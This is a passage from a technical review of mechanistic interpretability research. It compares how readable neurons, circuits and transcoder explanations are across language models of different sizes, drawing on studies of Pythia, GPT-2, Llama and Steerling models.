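The rule must also hold on at most half of all tokens. Without this coverage limit, the rule "always" would get a perfect recovery of 1 and a perfect inverse of 0. The limit also keeps random rules from passing. A rule that picks a random share *p* of tokens should have a recovery of about *p* and an inverse of about 1 − *p*, so with *p* at most 0.5 it falls well short of both thresholds.

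For the "import" or "from" rule, recovery is 100% and the inverse is 0%. Removing that weight raises the loss by only 0.00042, but all of the increase comes from those two words.

The researchers then scored each chosen rule on ten new samples of text. The robust rate counts only the weights whose rules reliably passed:

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|
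| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model, about 99% zeros | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model, about 98% zeros | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the nonzero weights that the researchers sampled from the MLP blocks. The sparse code model's rate is only about three times Pythia's on the original text, but the new text widens the gap, and its robust rate is nearly 40 times Pythia's. The exact percentages can differ by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stays the same.

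This is better evidence for weight-sparse training than the circuits are, because the rest of the model is intact during the test. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. Some of them may have a simple role that the rules can't express, because the rules are based on nearby tokens and not on the meaning of a passage or something far back in it. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, but a rule that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83.

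A rule also describes only when a single weight matters, and a neuron may combine several weights that matter in different contexts. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron fires on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and has 86 nonzero input weights. Among the 20 most influential, six raise its activation on such verbs, three lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure. The label "speech verbs" accurately describes the result but leaves out most of how the neuron computes it. Removing weights one at a time can also miss a pair that can compensate for each other, since the model may barely change until both are gone.

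### Familiar inputs and new ones

Drori's circuits agreed with the full model on the prompts used for pruning but disagreed on slightly different ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern without pruning. They trained a two-layer model with a 32-dimensional residual stream to close nested brackets of 20 kinds. They then simplified the second attention layer by compressing its queries and keys to as few as four dimensions, a common way to make them easy to plot.

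The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who studied the four-dimensional picture would have underestimated how well the original model had learned the rule.

A simplified model can also do better than the original. When the team made each query attend only to its single best match, the simplified model agreed with the original on new patterns but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, where the original scored about 75%. The original's weaker attention to other brackets seemed unnecessary on familiar inputs, but it caused some of the mistakes on deeper ones.

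The team also trained four-layer models on Java code, with about three million parameters if their layers have the usual proportions. Compressing the attention heads did more damage on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for closing brackets and repeating a name from earlier in the program, which both require the model to find one particular token. For repeated names, compressing one important head reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java produced no clear gap, so new inputs don't always expose a bad simplification.

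By this standard, Gao and colleagues' list circuit is one of the better-supported explanations, because it predicted mistakes on long lists that weren't in the pruning prompts.

### Explanations that skip a step

An explanation can match a model on every input it was built from and still get the model's steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this for cross-layer transcoders, which researchers use on much larger models. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit reads from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. This design is meant to avoid listing the same feature again at every layer.

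The researchers built a two-layer network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each +1 or −1, and computes whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer has four neurons, one for each way a pair can differ. For example, ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1) is 1 when *a* is +1 and *b* is −1, and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so the output is positive only if both pairs differ.

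An ordinary transcoder for each layer recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly but used no units in the second layer. Instead, four of its first-layer units acted as a lookup table, recognising the four input combinations with a positive answer and writing that answer directly. In the real network, cutting the connection between the layers makes the answer disappear.

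Training encourages a single unit to write to several layers because it penalises active units, and using an already active unit adds less penalty than activating new ones. Under one common penalty, a unit that writes equally strongly to *N* layers incurs about √*N* times the penalty of a unit that writes to one, while *N* separate units would incur *N* times the penalty.

The researchers' longer write-up reports signs of the same bias in real models. In GPT-2 small (about 125 million parameters), the cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B (about two billion parameters), the two tools led to different explanations of how the model completes a line of the MIT software licence with "sell". Ordinary transcoders found general features for lists of present-tense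 verbs, combined with some memorised text, while the cross-layer transcoder suggested pure memorisation. The verb features also affected the model's output on a made-up licence, which favours the first explanation, but nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer version could be right.

Ordinary transcoders can also add steps that the original model doesn't perform. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example, in which a transcoder was trained to imitate a network that computes absolute values. When one repeated input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder devoted a unit to memorising it, although the network treated that input like any other. The problem largely disappeared when the transcoder was required to match the network's response to small changes in the input.

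Commenters on the cross-layer work disagreed about whether skipped steps matter in themselves. One cared about them only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different methods. Correct predictions on new inputs may be enough for someone who wants to forecast a model's behaviour, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it.

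### Which of these faults grow with size?

As models get larger, pruning almost certainly has more freedom to find circuits that the model doesn't use. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, and about 10¹¹⁷ ways to choose them from 100,000. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) gives more direct evidence from image recognition. It found parts of untrained networks, with their random weights unchanged, that classified images well. As the networks became wider and deeper, the accuracy of these parts rose to match that of fully trained networks on a standard set of small photographs. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) supports this by proving that a sufficiently large random network contains a smaller one that performs well. A trained model differs from a random one, and a circuit found in it may well be real, but a low loss after pruning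 is weaker evidence of this in a larger model.

In large models, normalisation should also do more to make small circuits look better than they are. If *n* nodes write equally large vectors in unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows with √*n*. Keeping 10 nodes out of 1,000 then makes the final normalisation magnify their output 10 times more than in the full model, and keeping 10 out of 100,000 makes it 100 times more. This fault is the easiest to correct, because one can reuse the full model's scale at any size.

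There are reasons to expect transcoders to skip more steps in larger models, and reasons to expect them to skip fewer. A deeper model has more steps to skip, and the penalty for writing to many layers grows more slowly than the number of layers. It is about 1.4 instead of 2 for two layers, and about 9 instead of 80 for eighty. But a lookup table works well for four yes-or-no inputs because they have only 16 combinations. Thirty such inputs have about a billion, so a transcoder might have to represent the intermediate steps.

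New inputs are the hardest case to predict. A larger model may have learned more general rules, so a simplification could miss more, but it may also have seen so much text that fewer inputs are new to it. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time and expected that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger errors. They left large language models to future work.

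## Do neurons become easier or harder to read as models grow?

A larger model has more neurons but also learns more features, so theory doesn't settle whether its neurons should be easier or harder to read. Researchers have measured readability across model sizes in several ways, with mixed results.

### Finding the best neuron for a feature

Gurnee and colleagues began with a list of features and searched for neurons to match them. They chose more than 100 yes-or-no properties of text, including the language of a document, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a person. For each property, they recorded the activations *a* of the neurons in one layer on labelled text. They then trained a k-sparse probe to estimate the probability that the property is present:

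p = σ(w · a + b)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and at most *k* of the weights in *w* may be nonzero. Checking every possible set of neurons would take too long, so for the comparison across sizes the team trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights and retrained, working down from 256 neurons to one. They scored each probe on new text with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

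where P is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right and R is the share of real cases that it finds. If one neuron scores nearly as well as 256, the model represents the feature sparsely.

The team ran this search on seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. On average, representations became sparser as the models grew, but individual features behaved differently.

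| Change as the models grew | Example | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| The feature gained its own neuron | Facts about people, such as their occupation | Small models learn only the features that reduce the loss most |
| The feature split | Text in capital letters | A large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting |
| Little changed | Parts of speech | Even the smallest model has already learned them |

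These results concern the best neuron for each feature, not the typical one. The search covers about 524,000 neurons in the largest model, 43 times the roughly 12,000 in the smallest. A neuron that matches one feature well can also respond to others. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are too rare in random text to have lowered the score.

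The larger models still had polysemantic neurons. In the 70-million-parameter model, a neuron that fires on "prime factors" also fires on many unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found that adding the activations of three such neurons identified "social security" almost perfectly, although none of the three was specific to it. In all seven models, the early layers had the large input weights and strongly negative biases theoretically associated with superposition. The cleanest neurons were mostly in the middle layers and responded to the general context, such as French text or Go code.

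A single neuron also mattered less in the larger model. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. The effect was 40 times smaller, and the largest model had 43 times as many neurons. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the result is roughly what we would expect if the same computation were spread over more neurons. Someone could therefore label the French neuron in the largest model correctly and still know little about how that model processes French.

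All seven models belong to one family and were trained on the same text. Gurnee and colleagues still expected their basic findings to hold for GPT-4, a frontier model at the time.

### Descriptions written by a language model

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead tried to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). GPT-4 wrote the explanations and then predicted the neurons' activations from them. The researchers introduced the correlation score that Ferrao and colleagues later used for story models.

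Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, also describe a stricter score, which measures whether the explanation captures the neuron's effect on the model. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how far the next-token probabilities move, D(predicted). They do the same with the neuron's average activation, D(average), and compute

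ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

A score of 1 means the predicted activations are as good as the real ones, and 0 means they are no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Most explanations scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The average neuron in layer 10 scored 0.147, so its explanation accounted for about 2% of the variation in its activity. Neurons in Ferrao and colleagues' ordinary three-million-parameter model averaged 0.41, but that score came from a different explainer and different text, so the two averages are only roughly comparable.

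Scores fell in deeper layers, and Atkinson and Feucht write that scores also "plummet" as the model under study grows. OpenAI suggested the two trends might be connected, because later layers may be harder to explain. If so, a large model's average score could be lower because it has more late layers, even if its early neurons are as readable as a small model's.

Low scores may also be due to the explainer. Larger explainers earned higher scores, and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. A neuron that represents one subtle idea can therefore score as badly as one that mixes several simple ideas. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for combinations of neurons, called directions, that GPT-4 could explain, and the directions they found had an average score of 0.718. A high average is expected because the search favoured directions that score well, but it shows that GPT-4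 could describe some of what this layer represents when it wasn't limited to individual neurons.

Even a high-scoring explanation may be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL explanations and found high error rates among the most confident ones and little evidence that the neurons had the causal roles the explanations suggested.

### How many neurons a token needs

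Activation sparsity doesn't depend on anyone's ability to explain a neuron, but it is harder to define in recent models than in those with a ReLU. Most recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream x:

aᵢ = (uᵢ · x) × SiLU(gᵢ · x)

Here uᵢ and gᵢ are separate sets of input weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The activation can be positive or negative and is almost never exactly zero, so counting zeros would be uninformative.

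Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many activations a model can do without. For each token, they kept the largest activations, ignoring signs, until these made up a chosen fraction of the total, and set the rest to zero. Suppose eight neurons have activations of 5, −3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which total 10 ignoring signs. The first three make up 90% of the total, so at that fraction the other five are set to zero and the sparsity is 5/8, or 62.5%. The team defined a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it kept at least 99% of its average accuracy on nine standard tests.

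Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size in tests of Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and of models from the Llama and Qwen families. The trend was less regular in the Qwen models, possibly because their width and depth don't increase together, and the results varied considerably between tests.

The amount of training text matters too. *Sparsing Law* (2024) found that, as training data increased, activation sparsity in a 2.4-billion-parameter ReLU model followed a similar trend to that in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The limit for the 2.4-billion-parameter model was 93.52% of activations inactive. Developers often train their larger models on more text, so comparing released models may not separate the effect of size from that of data.

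*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) gives another reason to be cautious about extending such a trend. In simple two-layer networks, the share of active neurons rose with width, peaked near the point where the network could just fit its training data, and then fell. Anyone who had measured only the narrow networks would have predicted the wrong direction for the wide ones. The law that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to the Sparse Transformer can't predict this direction, because it describes how much performance suffers when designers limit the number of active neurons, not how many neurons a model uses without that limit.

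How hard a layer is to read depends on the number of active neurons as well as the share. A layer with 6,000 neurons and 50% sparsity has 3,000 active on each token, while one with 20,000 neurons and 70% sparsity has 6,000. The larger layer is sparser, but a reader has twice as many active neurons to consider.

### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

Far fewer neurons are involved in a single task. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters and about 459,000 neurons. In their main test, the model is given the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should score "have" higher than "has". Each prompt has a partner in which the subject switches between singular and plural. The measure *m* is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

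For each of four sentence patterns, the team used 300 pairs to estimate how much each neuron contributes to *m*. They kept the highest-ranked neurons, fixed all the others at their averages and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

where m(none) is the result with every neuron fixed at its average. They also ran the reverse test, in which the same fraction should be close to 0.

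About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, as few as the team needed with SAE features. A neuron that appears at two token positions is counted twice, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Neurons looked much worse than SAE features in earlier comparisons, and Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices.

The size of a circuit depends partly on where it is measured. Earlier studies used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, after the down-projection, which multiplies each neuron's activation by its output vector and adds up the results. Each output coordinate mixes contributions from thousands of neurons, and a single active neuron can change nearly all of the 4,096 coordinates. A circuit made of output coordinates may therefore need thousands of them to capture the effect of a few neurons. Measuring the activations before the down-projection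 made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs don't.

The other choice is how to estimate each neuron's contribution. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would be slow, so researchers use gradients, which measure how quickly *m* changes as an activation changes. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in small steps from its value on the partner prompt to its value on the actual prompt and averages the gradients along the way. This takes several passes through the model, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models.

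Arora and colleagues switched to a method called RelP, which needs only one pass. It treats the attention weights, the normalisation scale and the curved part of SiLU as constants, fixed at their values for the prompt in question. This removes most of the nonlinearity, and a neuron's estimated contribution becomes

(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where *a* is its activation on the actual prompt and *a′* is its activation on the partner prompt.

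The gated neurons need one correction because they still multiply two values read from the stream. If the values are 2x and 3x, their product is 6x². The gradient is 12x, and multiplying it by the input gives 12x², twice the true value. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product so the contributions add up to the right total. These simplifications affect only the ranking, since the team tested the final circuits on the unmodified model. Neurons had performed slightly worse than SAE features with integrated gradients, but RelP eliminated the difference.

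The neurons also came close to SAE features in Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters, which shows that single neurons are still useful units in a model more than 60 times the size of GPT-2 small. The study includes no model below two billion parameters, so it can't show whether circuits grow or shrink with size.

A small circuit can still contain neurons that respond to many things. The paired prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so the ranking doesn't measure a neuron's other responses. In a circuit of 500 units, one neuron takes negative values on plural subjects in English and positive values, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Another is positive at the end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural words in other languages. Automatic descriptions of other neurons in the circuit mention chemical production,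 the word "Times" and the name Lamborghini. These neurons may have a second, unrelated function, or the descriptions may be poor. When the researchers themselves examined the most important neurons, they found mostly grammatical features.

The connections between neurons add to the difficulty. When the team started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and kept only the strongest links between them, they needed about 100,000 links to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

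In their second case study, the researchers asked the instruction-trained version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. On most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. This is strong evidence that some neurons in an eight-billion-parameter model have a recognisable role that affects the output. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, so the results provide little information about the other 234.

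### Concepts labelled during training

Guide Labs has tried to train a larger model to be readable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report that the models they built become more interpretable with scale. The largest, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters.

The units they measure are not neurons. Their models have an extra module between the last layer and the output, which splits the final vector into three parts. The first, *k*, is a sum of directions for known concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The second, *u*, is a sum of directions for concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The score for a possible token *y* is then

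k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y is the output vector for that token. This makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each concept contributes. An automatic system labelled the training text with the known concepts, and the models trained to predict those labels. The study therefore tests whether a structure built into the model keeps working as the model grows, not whether readable units appear by themselves.

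The team trained models at four levels of computation, spanning three orders of magnitude. Some were ordinary next-token predictors, and others were diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. They measured four things:

- **Concept loss:** how poorly the module predicts the concept labels of new text.
- **Independence loss:** how much the known and unlabelled parts overlap.
- **Concept contribution:** the share of a token's score that comes from *k* and *u* rather than ε, ignoring signs.
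- **Concept alignment:** how well the tokens that a known concept promotes match its label, as rated by a language model from 1 to 5.

All four improved with more computation in both kinds of model. The researchers then fitted curves to the results from the smaller diffusion models and used those curves to predict the results for Steerling-8B. One fit used only computation, and the other used the number of parameters and training tokens as separate variables.

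| Metric | Better if | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three of the predictions are close, but the agreement on concept loss is less impressive than it looks because the value is so small. The first fit missed by up to 0.0004, which is about a fifth of it. Madsen and colleagues describe the measured independence loss as better than predicted. It is better than the first fit predicted, but two and a half times what the second predicted. The second fit had matched the small models more closely, yet its forecast was no better.

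Independence loss was also a problem during the training of the 8B model. It stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the final third and peaked at about 2.7. The team blamed the combination of a schedule that masked too much of the text and a growing reliance on the model's own concept predictions instead of the correct labels. The problem had not appeared in their smaller test runs. They then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, partly to repair it, and the 1.55 in the table is the loss after this extra training.

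Concept alignment is the most informative metric of readability, because no part of the training directly rewards it. It improved mainly with the number of training tokens, so making a model larger without more text might barely improve it. The two fits give different eventual limits for it, 3.92 and 5. Concept loss is less informative because the models train to reduce it, so one would expect it to improve with scale. Concept contribution is also less informative, because it counts unlabelled concepts as well as known ones. If known concepts supplied 10% of a token's score, unlabelled ones 78% and the remainder 12%, the metric would be 0.88, though a person could use the labels to explain only 10% of the score.

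The fixed library of concepts may make the improvement look larger than it is. The concept module would take up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The researchers think this makes the smallest models worse at predicting text, and it could plausibly lower their interpretability scores too. Eight billion parameters is large for a study of this kind, but the largest open-weight models have more than 100 times as many, so a forecast for frontier models would have to extend these curves much further.

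### Why the measurements disagree

The same change in a model can move these measures in different directions. Suppose a small model has one neuron for all text in capital letters, while a large model has three, for abbreviations (50% of cases), Python constants (30%) and shouting (20%). A probe limited to one neuron gets an F1 of 1 in the small model. In the large model, the best single neuron is the one for abbreviations, which has no false positives but detects only half the cases, so F1 drops to 0.67. Representation sparsity has fallen, although each neuron still has a clear meaning.

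Activation sparsity rises, because only one of the three neurons now fires on a given word. An explanation score could rise or fall, depending on whether the explainer recognises a Python constant. A circuit still needs only one neuron if the task involves just abbreviations, but it needs three if the task covers all capital letters. A metric based on a concept library might stay the same if the library's label is simply "capital letters".

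The measures also differ in which neurons they count, so both results could be correct. If 10% of the neurons were readable in the smallest Pythia model and 5% in the largest, the average explanation score would probably fall, as it did for Bills and colleagues. But the number of readable neurons would rise from about 1,200 to 26,000, making it easier to find a good match for a given feature, as Gurnee and colleagues often did.

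The blind rating in *Softmax Linear Units* is the closest thing to a single test across the whole range of model sizes. In ordinary models, the share of neurons rated interpretable barely changed with size, but the sample from the largest model (50 billion parameters) was so small that its true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 45%. The raters saw only strong activations, so they would also have missed any growing tendency for neurons to respond weakly to unrelated text.

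## Do mechanisms found in small models recur in larger ones?

A large model whose neurons are hard to read may still do a task the same way a small one does. If so, a researcher could work out the mechanism in the small model and then look for it in the large one. Testing this requires first deciding what counts as the same mechanism, since separately trained models never have the same weights.

### What counts as the same mechanism?

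Suppose that the second attention head in layer 4 of some model does a particular job. There is no reason to expect the second head in layer 4 of another model to do it too, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, like the order of neurons. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five other ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

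| Axis | What the two mechanisms share |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other parts of the model in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights or activations |

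Trott treats the first as the minimum and the others as further evidence. A shared function alone is weak evidence that two models work the same way, since they can do the same job by different steps. The relational axis comes closest to comparing those steps.

Trott tested timing and position on one of the simplest mechanisms in a transformer, a head that attends to the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each size, trained from different random seeds. He ran ten English stories of about 1,000 words each through every model at 16 points in training. In a sentence of *n* tokens, a head's score was

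R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A(i, i−1)

where A(i, i−1) is the share of attention that token *i* gives to the token before it, and the sum starts at the second token.

In all four sizes, the highest-scoring head usually emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak. The checkpoints around this stage are at least a factor of two apart, so the models' timing agrees only to within about that factor.

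The layer where the heads formed was less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, the heads showed only some tendency to form in the middle layers. Someone who found such a head in a small model could therefore predict roughly when one would form in a larger model, but not in which layer. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show that they affect the models' predictions in the same way.

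### Induction heads

Heads that attend to the previous token are also one half of the best-studied mechanism in language models. Elhage and colleagues found it in 2021 in two-layer models without MLP blocks. It continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier on, the mechanism makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". It works as follows:

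1. A head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "Dursley" now contains the information that "Mrs" came before.
2. When "Mrs" appears again, a head in a later layer looks for positions whose preceding token was "Mrs". It finds "Dursley".
3. The later head copies "Dursley" to the current position and raises its probability.

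The later head is called an induction head. It doesn't depend on which words are involved, so researchers usually test for it with sequences of random tokens. A standard model needs at least two layers to build one, because the later head uses the earlier head's output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for induction heads in 34 models throughout training. The largest series ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training. This happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the main comparison, and between about 1 and 3 billion in a series of small models.

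The models' ability to use earlier text improved in the same period. The team measured this ability by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there, whatever the size of the model. With a difference of 0.4, the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 (e^0.4) times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

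The two changes could have a common cause, so the team also intervened. They altered the keys in some models to

kⱼ′ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where kⱼ is the usual key of token *j* and *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. Every key can now include information about the preceding token, so a single layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models, which normally never go through the change, then did so, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads also removed almost all of the improvement from earlier text.

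The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on the series that runs up to 13 billion parameters, and they had only about 15 saved copies of each model. Each copy had been trained on roughly twice as much text as the one before, so two changes that happened at somewhat different times could look simultaneous. Larger models also have more heads, and other mechanisms that combine heads from two layers may form at the same time as induction heads and account for much of the improvement. The team rated its evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only correlational in large ones. Trott notes that researchers still disagree about how directly induction heads are involved.

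Models can behave the same way on repeated text but use different mechanisms. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second way to build an induction head. An early head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies the first one's position. A later head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The result is the same, but the early head does a different job, so the two versions match on the functional axis but not on the relational one. The models trained for the study couldn't use this method because they don't store positions in the residual stream, so the difference comes from a design choice rather than size.

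### One algorithm, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, made the most thorough comparison of whole circuits across sizes. They looked for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at up to 154 points during training on 300 billion tokens, and tested the behaviour of models of up to 12 billion parameters. They used four tasks:

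| Task | Example prompt | Right answer | Correlation between model size and circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | 0.60 |
| Greater than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | 0.90 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | 0.72 |

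The nodes of their circuits are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges are the connections between them. Each prompt has a corrupted partner with a different answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. The team used integrated gradients to estimate how much the result would change if an edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt. They then searched for the smallest set of highest-scoring edges that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when every other edge carried its corrupted value. For example, if a model favoured "Mary" over "John" by 4 points, the circuit had to favour her by at least 3.2.

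All the models except the smallest became about equally good at the tasks, and they learned them after similar amounts of text. The attention heads used for the tasks also appeared at similar times. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after two billion tokens. Heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence emerged between two and eight billion tokens.

Individual heads didn't keep their roles, however. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about four billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion. Another was the main head for continuing sequences, such as following "Thursday" with "Friday", until a head six layers deeper took over late in training. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

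To find out whether the method had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the 160-million-parameter model does the indirect-object task. It takes three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. Other heads pass this on to the heads that copy names, so that these attend to "Mary" instead.
3. The name-copying heads raise the score of "Mary", while another group lowers the score of the repeated name.

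For each step, the team removed the heads responsible and measured the damage as a share of the damage from removing every head that could affect that step. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It stayed stable over the rest of training and was also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, the larger models also used heads that directly detect a repeated token, which the 160-million-parameter model didn't. The heads that lower the score of repeated names help Pythia models reach the right answer, but in the original study of GPT-2 small (about 125 million parameters) they made the right answer less likely.

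This is good evidence that a method found in a small model can also operate in one 18 times as large. But the team looked for the small model's method in the larger ones, and with a share of 50% or 70%, another method could be operating alongside it. They also tested for a shared method on only one of the four tasks.

The growth of the circuits is harder to interpret. Larger models have more heads: Pythia-160M has 144 and Pythia-1.4B has 384, so a circuit that used the same fraction of each would be more than twice as large in the second. The suite also has only six sizes between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and only the correlation for the greater-than task does. If circuits do grow, a person has more parts to examine in a larger model even when the method is the same.

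The main limitation of this result is the choice of tasks. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that even small models can do, and model size made little difference to final performance. When a model with 160 million parameters does a task as well as one with 12 billion, there is little reason for training to produce a new method in the larger one. The researchers think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show a different pattern. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that, across the field, studying deliberately simple tasks may lead to findings that don't carry over to complex ones.

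The models are also unusually alike, since they belong to one family and were trained on the same data. This may be why they learn skills at the same time. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. If so, the training data determines the order, and models could learn a skill at the same time through different mechanisms.

Even within one model, a task may not have a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task, including the indirect-object task. A circuit that worked on one version also worked on the other in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Before concluding that a small and a large model use different circuits, researchers therefore need to check that the circuits differ more than those found in a single model with different sets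 of prompts.

### Neurons that recur

Attention heads are larger than neurons, and a model has far fewer of them. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether single neurons recur across models that differ only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens of the Pile through each of five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium (about 355 million parameters).

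For every neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated with it most strongly. Some correlation is likely by chance when there are tens of thousands of candidates, so they also measured the best correlation after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, which removes the privileged basis. A neuron's excess correlation is

average of (best match among real neurons − best match after mixing)

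over the four other models. The team called a neuron universal if this was above 0.5. A neuron whose best matches average 0.75, for instance, against 0.20 after mixing, has an excess of 0.55 and counts. They did the same with Pythia-160M.

| Model | Neurons | Universal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) | 36,864 | About 1,530 | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million) | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.3% |
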